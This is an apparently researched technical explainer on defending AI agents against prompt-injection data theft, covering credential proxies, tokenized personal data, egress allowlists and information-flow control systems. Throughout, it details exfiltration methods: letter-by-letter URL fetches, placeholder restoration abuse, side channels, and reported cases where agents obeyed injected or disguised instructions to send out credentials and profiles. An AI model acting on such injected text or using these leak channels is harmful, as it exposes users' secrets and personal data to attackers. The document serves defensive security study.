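OpenAI's vaults support this design as well. In OpenAI's example, the developer stores a GitHub credential and ties it to the address of GitHub's MCP server. When the agent needs a bug report, the model writes a tool call, and OpenAI's service connects to that server and logs in. The agent receives neither the credential nor a placeholder. The example uses no sandbox and permits only two tools, one for searching issues and one for reading them.

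Managed Agents likewise ties each credential of this kind to a server's address. If no stored credential matches the address, Anthropic's service tries to connect without one, and the connection fails if the server requires a login.

This design avoids most of the hard cases above. Anthropic notes that the outside service makes the authenticated request directly, so nobody has to intercept TLS. The service can also sign requests because it holds the real secret, and an operator can choose which operations it offers. If it offered only OpenAI's two reading tools, the shop's agent couldn't publish the customer file on GitHub, but it couldn't deliver the repair either.

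Relying on tool servers limits flexibility, because someone has to build one for each service and the agent can do only what that server offers. Coding agents rely heavily on ordinary command-line programs, which expect to find a credential in a variable or a file. Anthropic later added placeholders to Managed Agents for these programs. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* names the software company Notion as one of the first users. Notion's agents already had MCP tools, and the company added its command-line program so that the agents could upload files.

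### A stand-in credential with its own limits

When Claude Code runs on the web, it works in a virtual machine on Anthropic's servers, and all its GitHub traffic goes through a dedicated proxy. The git program in the machine holds a credential that Anthropic made to work only at the proxy. The proxy verifies it, checks the operation and then swaps it for the developer's real GitHub credential, which Anthropic keeps encrypted on its servers and never sends to the virtual machine.

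A placeholder is only a string for the proxy to find, and the host list is the main check on its use. The git proxy also checks which operation the agent requests. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, it limits pushes to the session's branch and API requests to repositories attached to the session. Cloning, fetching and pull requests work normally. If injected text told the shop's agent to push the customer file to another repository, the proxy would block the push, but it would still allow a pull request that exposed the file in the shop's own public repository.

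Checking the credential also helps when an attacker supplies their own. Injected text can contain the attacker's key for a service on the allowlist. A proxy that only replaces placeholders leaves that key unchanged, so the agent can upload the data to the attacker's account. Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, now uses a proxy that allows requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the session's own token.

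This kind of proxy takes more work to build because the builder has to understand each service's operations. Anthropic has built one for GitHub but not for the other services used in the same environment. Claude Code on the web has no store for other secrets. Any command can read the environment variables a developer sets there, and Anthropic tells users not to put credentials in them.

### How a masked credential can still leak

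The real credential replaces the masked one as a request leaves the sandbox. Some services repeat the request in their response, for debugging or in an error message. If a permitted host does this, the real credential enters the sandbox with the response.

An example in OpenAI's documentation shows how easily this could happen. It demonstrates domain secrets, a placeholder feature of OpenAI's hosted containers. The model is told to send a dummy secret to httpbin.org, a public test service, which returns the request's headers, and then to report what it sees. OpenAI says that raw secrets don't appear in the context visible to the model, but it describes no filter on responses. Without one, the model would see the secret in the test service's response. Anthropic says that substitution in Managed Agents applies only to outbound traffic.

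A filter could search responses for the real value, but it would miss a value that the server had encoded or split. It is safer to keep services that repeat requests back in their responses off the credential's host list.

A proxy can leak a real credential if it replaces placeholders in request bodies as well as headers. For example, injected text could make the agent post a public GitHub comment containing the placeholder. The comment travels in the body of a request to api.github.com, a permitted host, so the proxy would insert the real credential and the comment would expose it. Managed Agents substitutes in both places by default, but developers can limit substitution to headers. Anthropic calls this the narrower configuration because agents often build request bodies from the content they are working on.

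Some services exchange a stored secret for a temporary session token. The proxy inserts the stored secret correctly, but the service's response brings the new token into the sandbox unmasked. Anthropic advises developers to perform this exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

### Secrets and tools that masking doesn't cover

Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so it masks or blocks only the files and variables that the developer names. The same credential can easily exist in two places. If the shop's developer masks only `GH_TOKEN` and gh also has a copy of the token in its configuration file, the agent can read that copy.

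An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why an unlisted file matters. A researcher persuaded an employee to paste an ordinary-looking prompt into Claude Code. Its setup steps included a request to read the file where AWS programs keep their credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user rather than a stranger's web page, the result is weak evidence of how often prompt injections succeed, but it shows that a model can directly access a well-known credential file when the request looks routine. Anthropic concluded that only egress controls and limits on file access would have prevented the theft.

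Masking also applies only to sandboxed shell commands. The model can still read the real credential from gh's configuration file with Claude Code's built-in file-reading tool, unless the developer blocks that path with a separate permission rule.

A fix for an unrelated problem can also undo the masking. On macOS, a developer might run gh outside the sandbox to get around its certificate errors. Anthropic notes that gh then runs with its stored credentials. The developer therefore loses masking for the program that uses the GitHub credential most.

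Other platforms leave a similar choice to the developer. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes have separate settings for vault credentials and ordinary environment variables, and OpenAI warns that code written by the agent can read the environment variables.

### Scope and lifetime

A masked credential can still leak, so its scope (the set of actions it permits) and its lifetime matter because they limit what a thief could do with it and for how long. Scope matters even if nobody steals the credential, because an injected agent can still use it. If the shop's credential can open every repository the developer can reach, the agent can open them too.

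GitHub offers ways to limit what a token can access. Mistral AI's *GitHub repositories and permissions* explains how the company's coding agent gets access through a GitHub app. When the agent acts for a user, its token can do only what both the user's and the app's permissions allow. A second type of token, for actions by the app itself, covers only the repositories where someone has installed the app.

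When OpenAI can't hide a key from an agent, it limits what the key can do. Developers who run an agent's environment on their own machines have to put a key inside it, where the agent's code can read the key. OpenAI therefore uses a separate key that can only connect environments. In Cowork, Anthropic gives each session its own limited token, which it can revoke without affecting the user's own token.

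Short-lived credentials limit the damage when a secret comes back in a response or sits in a file that nobody listed. Frequent expiry would interrupt the agent's work, but a broker can renew the credential in the background. OpenAI's and Anthropic's vaults can both store a long-lived refresh token and use it to get new access tokens as old ones expire. Anthropic sends the refresh token only to an address that the developer sets when creating the credential and that nobody can change afterward.

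When a developer replaces a credential early, running sessions in Managed Agents pick up the new value from the vault, but an existing sandbox hosted by OpenAI keeps the old value until the developer starts a new session. Deleting a credential from OpenAI's vault doesn't stop a running session or cancel the credential at GitHub. If someone has stolen the credential, it keeps working for them until the shop's developer revokes it at GitHub.

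## How personal data is tokenized

Masking a GitHub credential does not protect the shop's customer file. Personal data is harder to mask than a credential because a name can appear anywhere in a file, an email or a bug report, whereas a developer knows which variable holds a credential. A customer's address may also legitimately go to several services, such as the mail service, the courier and the accounts program, while a credential belongs to only one.

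The usual way to mask personal data is tokenization, which replaces each value with a placeholder and keeps a table linking the two. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* described using it to copy customer contacts from Google Sheets to Salesforce, a sales database. The agent writes a short program that reads each spreadsheet row and updates the matching record. The MCP client, the part of the harness that connects to tool servers, intercepts the rows and replaces the contact details with placeholders. If the model reads the rows, it sees `[EMAIL_1]`, `[PHONE_1]` and `[NAME_1]`. When the program sends a row to Salesforce, the client restores the real values, so they never enter the model's context.

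### Three customers and one email

Suppose the shop's customer file has three rows and a column for notes:

| Name | Email | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Amara Osei | amara.osei@example.com | Charged twice on 3 March |
| Tom Becker | tom.becker@example.com | Leave the parcel with June next door |
| Ines Duarte | ines.duarte@example.com | Deliver to the lighthouse museum, which she runs |

The developer gives the agent an email tool and asks it to tell the customer who was charged twice that a refund is coming.

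1. The model calls a tool to read the file. Before the result enters the context, a detection program searches it for personal data.
2. The program replaces each value it finds. A value that occurs again gets the same placeholder, so the model can recognize a returning customer.
3. The program stores each pair, such as `[EMAIL_1]` and Amara's address, in a session table that the agent can't read.
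4. The model writes a call to the mail tool, addressed to `[EMAIL_1]` and starting "Dear [NAME_1]". A program outside the model puts the real values back and passes the message to the mail service.

In step 4, the model is working from this version of the file:

| Name | Email | Note |
|---|---|---|
| `[NAME_1]` | `[EMAIL_1]` | Charged twice on 3 March |
| `[NAME_2]` | `[EMAIL_2]` | Leave the parcel with June next door |
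| `[NAME_3]` | `[EMAIL_3]` | Deliver to the lighthouse museum, which she runs |

Amara receives an ordinary email. If the mail tool returns a confirmation containing her address, the first two steps must also run on that confirmation, or the address will still enter the context.

The session table is now the most valuable thing to steal. *BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) recommends keeping it out of prompts, search indexes and general logs, and deleting it soon after the task. In that design, a thief who reads one session's table gets all the values from that session but none from others without the master secret. Deletion isn't always possible. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the table in a database on the user's device because the agent's long-term memory contains placeholders that it will need to restore in later sessions.

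### What detection misses

*Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes a program that detects personal data using three methods. The first searches for data the service already has. For example, if a support ticket belongs to Amara Osei, the program can search for her name and address directly. The second matches patterns, such as the form of an email address. The third uses a language-processing model to recognize names nobody supplied in advance. The program then merges overlapping matches and assigns the placeholders.

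A developer can mark the name and email columns as sensitive, but the notes are harder. In the example, the detector mistook June, the neighbor, for the month. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, built test documents around difficulties like this. In some, an identity number is written in words or has a typo in one digit. The typo breaks the number's checksum, so a detector that relies on the checksum will skip the number, although a person could probably still work out whose it is. A tool may also lack a category for some kinds of data. Three of the five existing tools in the comparison had none for organizations.

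Even a small error rate is serious in long documents. Beskorovainyi's English documents contain about 26 sensitive values each. If a detector caught 99% of values and its misses were independent, it would still leave at least one value readable in about 23% of such documents.

### Three forms of placeholder

A placeholder can reveal almost nothing about the value it replaces, or it can reveal its type, or it can imitate it.

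| Form | Stand-in for Amara's address | What it hides | What the model can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque label | `BPSMAP-7f3a9c-1` | The value and its type | Whether the same value occurs again |
| Typed and numbered label | `[EMAIL_1]` | The value | That it is an email address, and a different one from `[EMAIL_2]` |
| Realistic substitute | `jonas.hale@example.net` | The value, and the fact that anything is missing | The format, and anything the substitute deliberately preserves |

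An opaque label reveals the least, but the model can't tell whether it belongs in the address field or the greeting. Ma and colleagues suggest supplying the type separately when the model needs it, which loses part of the privacy advantage. Typed labels let the model plan the email without seeing the address, but a thief can learn from them what kinds of data the shop holds and, from the numbering, roughly how much.

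Programs that check formats may reject both kinds of label. A realistic substitute passes the check, and it can also support some calculations that a label such as `[DATE_1]` can't. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) describes a system that numbers the days in a cycle of N days and moves a date by a secret shift. The system restores the date by calculating (shown date − shift) mod N. Suppose a charge was made on 3 March and the shift is 170 days, so the model receives 20 August. When asked for a refund deadline two weeks after the charge, the model answers 3 September, which the system restores to the correct date, 17 March.

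However, realistic substitutes are riskier than placeholders such as `[EMAIL_1]`. If the original address isn't restored, an email to the placeholder can't be delivered, but an email to a plausible invented address may reach a stranger. The model and anyone who reads its output can also treat the substitute as real.

Models don't always copy labels exactly. Beskorovainyi's restoration program had to handle labels with a missing bracket or the wrong kind of bracket, and models sometimes invented labels that the tool had never issued. *PromptGraph* (2026) uses a program that restores a label only if the identifier is in the private table and the entry passes further local checks. A damaged label then stays in the text, so a customer might receive an email that starts "Dear [NAME_1", which is embarrassing but leaks no data.

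Checking that a label exists doesn't stop an attacker, because labels like `[EMAIL_2]` are easy to guess. An attacker who has never seen the file could hide text in a bug report that asks for `[EMAIL_1]` to `[EMAIL_500]`. *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a version of Android modified for agents, adds a long random identifier to the data type, as in `<home-address:uuid>`. Nobody can guess the identifier in advance, but an injected agent can still copy it from its own context.

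### Restoration must depend on the destination and the action

Suppose the hidden text in the bug report is an instruction to email the customer list to an outside address. The model has only placeholders, so it copies those into the message. If the mail tool restores placeholders in every call, it fills in the real names and addresses and sends them to the attacker, even though the model never saw them.

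Tokenization protects data after an injection only if the decision to restore the real values depends on where the data is going and what the call does with it. The basic mechanism in Anthropic's article restores values when the agent shares them in another tool call. The article treats rules for where data may flow as an optional addition that developers can define. It claims that the basic mechanism keeps the agent from accidentally logging or processing sensitive data, which is true but doesn't show that it stops an attacker.

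| Tool call | If every call restores values | If destination and action decide |
|---|---|---|
| Email to `[EMAIL_1]` about the refund | Amara receives it | Amara receives it |
| Email to the attacker listing every placeholder | The attacker gets three real contacts | The attacker gets placeholders or nothing |
| Public GitHub comment listing every placeholder | Anyone can read the contacts | Readers see placeholders |
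| Email to `[EMAIL_1]` with text the attacker wrote | Amara receives it | Amara still receives it |

The first two calls use the same tool and mail server, so a list of permitted hosts, the main check on a masked credential, can't distinguish them. The rule has to check the recipient field. Even that check doesn't stop the last call, which reveals no customer data to the attacker but lets the attacker deceive Amara in the shop's name.

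Ma and colleagues tried a rule that restores values only for recipients the user named in the original request. Injected text arrives later, through a tool, so it can't add a recipient. Their test was too small to show a clear benefit, and the rule would also block the refund email, because the developer asked for "the customer who was charged twice" without naming anyone.

A more flexible rule lets the user decide which outside parties may receive each data item. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that stores a permission for each pair of item and party. In one example, the user wants a file emailed to Alice. The model writes a plan that reads the file, looks up an item named `alice_email_address`, and sends an email whose fields refer to the results of the first two steps. A separate program runs the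 plan and fills in the values. Before sending, it checks what each outside party would learn, including the mail provider and Alice. If it has no stored answer for a pair, it asks the user and normally saves the reply.

GAAP also tracks data that comes back from parties the agent shared it with. If the agent gives Amara's address to a courier, the courier's later replies may contain it, so GAAP treats those replies as carrying the address and checks them before the agent passes them on. GAAP's weak point is its reliance on the description of each tool. Permission to share an address with GitHub for a private record would also cover a public comment, unless the description lists the public as a separate party.

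Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, tie restoration to one exact request. Their placeholder is a reference ID, and a trusted store records who may use it, in which session, until when and for which destinations. Sending an email then takes four steps:

1. The model proposes the email, with reference IDs where the private data belongs.
2. A trusted gateway writes out the complete request in a fixed form, including the recipient and the channel, and computes a keyed fingerprint of it.
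3. A policy engine approves or refuses that fingerprint.
4. A separate program, the only one that can reach the mail service, computes the fingerprint again. It restores the values and sends the email only if the approval matches, is recent and hasn't been used before.

If an injected agent changes the recipient after step 3, the fingerprint changes and the approval no longer applies. This guarantees that the approved request is the one that runs, but not that the policy was right to approve it. Ma and Schmid report that the attacks that still succeeded stayed within the policy, for instance by using a permitted kind of action with a recipient the attacker chose.

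All these rules depend on where data is going or where it came from. *The Framing Gap* favors such checks because rewording or encoding a message doesn't get past them. Domain fronting can disguise the destination of a web request, but not the recipient of an email.

### Hiding data from the provider or from an attacker

Tokenization can be used to keep personal data from the company that runs the model or from an attacker who steers the agent. A design can achieve either aim without the other, but product descriptions often conflate the two.

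To keep personal data private from the provider, a system has to detect it before any text leaves the user's machine. The system can restore the original values freely, since the only risk considered is what the provider receives. The systems in *MemPrivacy*, *Veil-Then-Reveal* and *PromptGraph* all restore values locally in the model's answer. Xia and Park (2026) state that *SlotGuard*, a system with the same aim, can't stop data theft by prompt injection.

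Even restoring the real values in an answer can leak them. An injected model could write an image link to the attacker's server with `[EMAIL_1]` in the URL. If the local program restores the whole answer before the chat window displays it, and the window loads outside images, the image request sends Amara's real email address to that server.

In the reverse case, a company hosts both the model and the agent and tokenizes data on its own servers. The company holds the real values, so the customer gains no privacy from it, but an injected model still can't read them. Stanley and colleagues make this point about running GAAP in a provider's cloud. When GAAP runs on the user's machine, it also keeps the data private from the model's provider, because it treats the provider as one more outside party that needs permission. GAAP doesn't protect what the user types, so the user has to ask "Given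 my age, am I eligible to vote?" rather than state the age.

### People the remaining text identifies

The masked file leaves out Ines's name and address but still includes her job, running a lighthouse museum. Few people do that, so an attacker who receives the file can use the detail to search for her.

Language models have made such searches easy. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took 24 interviews with scientists from a public dataset and used ordinary models with web search to link six of the interviews to specific published works. In some cases this identified the person interviewed. The models' safeguards didn't prevent it, because Li could split the search into harmless-looking tasks. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) estimates that its agents correctly identified at least 9 of 125 participants in a dataset. These rates don't apply to a customer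 file, because a long interview about published research contains many more clues than a delivery note. According to *AgentDoxx* (2026), earlier evaluations of anonymization had considered only attackers without web search.

An attacker may also guess a missing value from the text around it. Ma and colleagues gave a model masked text and four candidates for a value that their best detector had removed. The model chose correctly 64% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. A real attacker rarely has a list of four candidates, but might well have a list of the shop's likely customers.

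Better detection of names doesn't solve this. The shop would have to remove the note about the museum, and then the parcel wouldn't arrive.

### When the model needs the real value

Some tasks depend on the value itself. If Tom complains that his email address is misspelled in the shop's records, the model receives two different placeholders, which don't show that the addresses differ by one letter.

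A trusted program can do part of the work instead. In Zhao and colleagues' system, the agent asks a vault to compare, check or reformat values, and gets another placeholder if the result is sensitive. SecureClaw gives the model the reference ID and a short summary, such as an invoice's vendor, amount and due date. *MemPrivacy* lets users choose how sensitive a value must be before the system masks it, so the model can read the rest.

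Each of these deliberately releases some information, and a prompt-injected agent can use whatever the model receives. Even a comparison that returns only yes or no reveals a little about the value, and an agent can run many comparisons.

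## What the controls can guarantee in theory

Detectors and model training lower the chance that an attack succeeds. Egress control and masking can make certain outcomes impossible, whatever the model writes. Each guarantee depends on assumptions about the rest of the system, and an attacker who finds a false assumption doesn't have to defeat the control itself.

### Blocking direct callbacks

An allowlist that refuses all other destinations guarantees that an injected agent can't contact the attacker's server directly. The guarantee has three premises:

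- Every outbound request passes through the filter, including DNS lookups and requests from tools outside the sandbox.
- The filter identifies the real destination, which domain fronting can prevent.
- No permitted destination passes the data on to the attacker or publishes it.

An operator can test the first two premises, but the third depends on other companies' servers. *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* (Willison, 2026) collects cases where the third was false. The email assistant Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms, and a form can store data that arrives in a web address. Salesforce's list still included a domain that had expired, and researchers registered it, so the premise became false without any change to the list.

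A permitted service can also leak a small amount of data without publishing any content. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that a web search can have publicly observable effects, such as changing a site's visitor statistics. The package server on the shop's allowlist publishes download counts. An attacker who owns several little-used packages could have the agent download one of them and see which count rises.

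### OpenAI's exact-address check

A coding agent may need only three hosts, but ChatGPT has to open pages from all over the web. OpenAI gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites doesn't suit ChatGPT. Many legitimate sites have redirects, so a link can start on a trusted site and forward the request, with its data, to an attacker. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, and people would learn to click through them without thinking.

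OpenAI therefore checks whether the exact address was already public. It runs a crawler that records addresses from public web pages, as a search engine does, and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. An address in this index is unlikely to contain a user's private data, because the crawler found it independently of that user. The check works as follows:

1. The agent is about to load an address automatically, for example to open an article or display an image.
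2. ChatGPT looks for the full address in the index.
3. If the address is there, it loads.
4. If not, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. In the second case, the page loads only if the user opens it.

According to Embrace The Red, ChatGPT also accepts any address that the user has typed into the chat.

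Suppose injected text tells ChatGPT to add Amara's email address to a link to the attacker's site. The crawler has never seen the resulting URL, so ChatGPT doesn't load it automatically. A redirect link containing her email address fails for the same reason.

OpenAI claims only that the check prevents the agent from quietly leaking user data through the address itself. This claim needs qualifying because the agent's choice among indexed addresses depends on the conversation, even though the index does not.

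Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, described in 2023 how to exploit this choice. An attacker sets up one page for each letter and digit, and the injected text tells the agent to spell out a secret by visiting them in turn. If the crawler has indexed those 36 pages, every visit passes the check. Rehberger says the method still works in principle and that OpenAI acknowledges it in its paper on the check, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. Many large websites already have enough indexed pages, and an attacker could expand the set from 36 pages to thousands.

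### How much the choice of address can leak

If the attacker can observe which of N addresses the agent fetches, each fetch carries log₂ N bits. With 36 addresses, a fetch carries about 5.17 bits. A random 40-character key of lower-case letters and digits holds 40 × 5.17, or about 207 bits, so the agent needs 40 fetches to leak it, one per character. With 65,536 addresses, each fetch carries 16 bits, and 13 fetches are enough.

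Rehberger proposes that ChatGPT either keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, so that a second visit sends no new request, or refuse to visit the same address twice in a session. The attack is already harder to carry out because browsers store some pages and requests may arrive out of order.

With only 36 addresses, a ban on repeat visits protects the key within one session. The agent can send the most information by fetching all 36 in a chosen order. There are 36! possible orders, so the choice carries log₂(36!), or about 138 bits. The option of stopping early adds less than two bits. If the attacker can't see the order, they learn only whether the agent fetched each address, so the limit is 36 bits.

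A larger set of addresses removes most of this protection:

| Addresses | Repeat visits | Order visible to the attacker | Fetches needed for the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Allowed | Yes | 40 |
| 36 | Forbidden | Yes | Impossible, at most about 138 of 207 bits |
| 36 | Forbidden | No | Impossible, at most 36 of 207 bits |
| 65,536 | Allowed | Yes | 13 |
| 65,536 | Forbidden | Yes | 13 |
| 65,536 | Forbidden | No | 16 |

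A simple code is enough for the attacker. With 1,440 addresses, one for each combination of 40 positions and 36 characters, the agent can spell out the key in 40 fetches, in any order and without repeating an address.

A limit on the number of fetches would restrict the leak more directly. Five fetches, each to one of 65,536 addresses, carry about 80 bits, far less than the key. But a six-digit login code holds only about 20 bits, so two fetches would reveal it. These calculations ignore timing, which could carry more information if the attacker can measure the gaps between requests.

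Anthropic has a comparable rule for web_fetch, the tool Claude's chat product uses to open pages. The tool loads only addresses that the user entered or that the search tool returned. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found an exception: web_fetch could also follow links on pages it had already opened. A hostile site contained instructions for Claude to find the user's profile by following links letter by letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. The site could generate new links at each step, so the attacker didn't need indexed pages, and a ban on repeat visits wouldn't have helped. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

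Rehberger's last concern is that a developer who doesn't know about OpenAI's check may build a feature without it. The leak calculation applies only to requests that go through the check.

### What masking hides

Costa and colleagues' formal model also describes masking. The system creates a new placeholder for each value that a tool returns. The version with security rules also checks whether the recipients may read a value before it runs a call containing that value.

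If two runs differ only in the shop's GitHub credential, the model receives the same text in both, including the same placeholder, so it has the same chance of writing any given request. Only GitHub receives anything different. An attacker who sees everything except the traffic to GitHub therefore can't tell which credential the shop has.

The argument fails if the placeholder depends on the value. Suppose the shop replaced each email address with its hash, a fixed-length code that anyone can compute from the address. An attacker with a list of likely customers could hash every address on the list and look for matches. A random placeholder or a plain number prevents this.

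Masking also fails if the credential reaches the model another way, such as through a second copy in an unlisted file or a response that repeats the request. The system must restore the credential only for a destination authorized to receive it, and that destination must not reveal it.

Even when all these premises hold, masking protects a random 40-character key better than a name. The key remains practically impossible to guess, but the attacker can still look up a customer's name from unmasked details, such as the fact that the customer runs a lighthouse museum.

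### Using a credential without possessing it

Masking keeps an attacker from possessing the shop's GitHub credential, but an injected agent can still use it through the proxy. If the credential's scope allows it, the agent can cause three kinds of harm:

- It can delete a repository. The request contains no private data, so there is nothing for a content check to find.
- It can publish private code by changing a repository's setting from private to public. The code is already on GitHub's servers and never passes through the shop's proxy.
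- It can read the shop's other private repositories. Their contents enter the context unmasked, and the agent can then send them to any permitted destination.

Tallam and Miller (2025) make the same point about sandboxes in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. If a sandbox permits outgoing email, an injected agent can send sensitive data in a plausible message.

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality (who can learn something) from integrity (who can influence it). Egress control and masking mainly protect confidentiality. Costa and colleagues note that restricting who may receive data doesn't stop an injection from causing a tool call, although it limits the damage. To prevent misuse of a credential, a system also has to check whether untrusted text influenced the decision to use it.

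### Information-flow control

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before each tool call. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result carries the restrictions of both. Text made from both trusted and untrusted sources is untrusted. If A, B and C may read one source, and B, C and D may read the other, only B and C may read the result. A language model's output can draw on anything in its context, so it normally takes the combined labels of the whole context.

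Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two rules:

- **Trusted action:** the call may run if only trusted data influenced the decision to make it.
- **Permitted flow:** a call that sends data out may run if every recipient is entitled to read the data.

Actions with serious consequences must satisfy the first rule, while calls that send data out can satisfy either. These rules would handle a case that the shop's allowlist could not. After the agent reads the bug report, its context is untrusted, but everything in it is public, so the agent may still open a public pull request. If the hidden text then makes the agent read the customer file, only the shop's staff may read what the agent writes, so the system refuses the pull request. The system also refuses to let the agent delete a repository, because untrusted text may have influenced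 that decision.

The labels must be correct, which is difficult for a coding agent. In the model that Costa and colleagues use, a tool's output takes the labels of everything the tool may read. A shell command can read most files on the computer, so its output would be as restricted as the most private file it can read, and the agent would soon be unable to publish anything. A sandbox that hides the customer file from commands would reduce the problem.

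#### CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, tries to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it develops his own earlier proposal for two separate models. For the shop's refund email, it would work like this:

1. A privileged model sees only the developer's request. It writes a short program that reads the customer file, finds the address of the customer who was charged twice and sends the email.
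2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the file and extracts the address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records which data each value came from.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks whether the rules permit this recipient. If not, it can ask the developer.

Step 4 is necessary because text hidden in the file could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. Willison's original design had no such check.

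*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's guarantee in two parts. The agent follows a program based only on the user's request and other trusted information, and every tool call obeys the security rules. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new branch. The guarantee assumes that the user's request is honest and the security rules are correct. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that writing and maintaining these rules is a burden.

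#### FIDES

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan as it goes. The system hides untrusted results behind variable names, which the model can pass to tools without reading the contents. The model can read a variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and the system blocks some later actions. It can also query a quarantined model whose answer is restricted, for example to yes or no. An attacker can influence a yes-or-no answer, but it carries only one bit.

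FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy, which means that a fixed sequence of tool calls has the same publicly visible effects on any two sets of data that differ only in their secrets. However, secrets can still influence which calls the agent makes. For example, an agent can reveal a medical test result by sending one harmless email if the result is positive and a different one if it is negative, even though neither email contains the result.

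Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because stopping indirect leaks as well would require blocking nearly every publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in the company's Agent Framework, where Microsoft classes it as experimental.

#### LLMbda

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a stronger property for a small programming language designed for agents. If two runs differ only in their secrets, their public results have the same probabilities, although an observer may still learn something from whether the program finishes. The proof, verified with the proof checker Lean, covers programs that a model writes while the agent is running.

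The guarantee holds only if developers label data sources correctly and put checks on sensitive tools. The language also lets a program relabel untrusted data as trusted, which is called endorsement. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement can't weaken the protection of secrets, but it can let an attacker influence actions.

### What the checks cost in completed tasks

Strict rules also block legitimate work. Most measurements of the work lost use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with planted injections. *SPA* (2026) adds a result for a system that plans before it reads untrusted data.

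| System | Test | Completed without rule checks | Completed with them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with labels | Banking, GPT-4o | 98.8% | 37.5% | Costa and colleagues |
| FIDES | Banking, GPT-4o | 65.0% | 52.5% | Costa and colleagues |
| CaMeL | Banking, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% | Garby and colleagues |
| SPA | Average over all four areas | 53.0% | 29.0% | *SPA* |

How much security the checks add depends on the rest of the design. In Costa and colleagues' test across AgentDojo, 152 genuine attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without checks, and the checks stopped all of them. In SPA, separate planning had already stopped nearly all attacks. The checks stopped the remaining four, all from one banking task, but nearly halved the completion rate.

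Some tasks inherently conflict with the rules. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of actions solves it for all possible data. About 44% of the banking tasks are data-dependent, including one that tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Fixing a bug from a stranger's report is too, because the right change depends on what the report says.

Endorsement recovers some of these tasks. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, which decides what to endorse before it reads any untrusted data. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the rate of CaMeL with its checks on. The test has only 16 different tasks, though, and the margin of error is about 19 percentage points. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had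 replaced the file. Withholding endorsement would block the attack, but it would also block the legitimate payment.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison exaggerates how much such checks reduce an agent's usefulness, because an agent without them normally has to ask a person before every consequential action. They measure the share of tasks that an agent completes without human approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, the ordinary agent completed 24.3%, FIDES 50.1% and their own system, Prudentia, 59.1%. Prudentia gives the model the rules so that it can take them into account when planning. It can also ask the user once to endorse an email containing ten tasks, instead of asking for ten approvals. This measure is fair only if people actually review each action.

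A defense can also interfere less with the agent's work by guaranteeing less. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) checks only where the sensitive inputs to a tool call came from. A model that sees only trusted information decides which sources may supply each input. For the shop's refund email, it could require the recipient's address to come from the shop's protected customer records. An ordinary program enforces that decision, so an address that appears only in the attacker's text can't become the recipient. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of tasks with ROPE and 46.7% without a defense. With ROPE, 0.3% of attacks succeeded. The attacker may still influence inputs that the rules leave unrestricted, such as the text of a message.

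### Leaks that labels miss

Even an agent that obeys every rule can reveal secrets through its behavior. Tallam and Miller describe a program that takes a secret number and fetches a harmless page that many times. No request contains the number, but anyone with access to the website's log can learn it by counting the visits. An error that occurs only for certain secrets also reveals information, as does the time a task takes.

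CaMeL's developers examined examples of leaks through indirect requests, errors and timing. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), CaMeL's strict mode also tracks how secrets influence the program's choices, which addresses the first two examples. The timing example needs a clock, which CaMeL doesn't provide to its programs. *PolicySniff* studies a different channel, which labels on tool calls can't prevent. Someone who shares a graphics processor with the agent measures their own computations to infer which policy the agent is using.

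Garby and colleagues found two further leaks in CaMeL, one of which involves code that doesn't run. Suppose a program changes a variable only if a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never happens, so CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as secret. But the unchanged value reveals that the balance is high, and a later step can send an email that depends on that value. An attacker normally can't use injected text to write CaMeL's program, so they would need the privileged model to produce code of this form for the user's own task.

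The other leak comes from CaMeL's retry loop, which runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels. Whether the rules block an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. Randori avoids this by testing and repairing its program on artificial data before running it on the real data.

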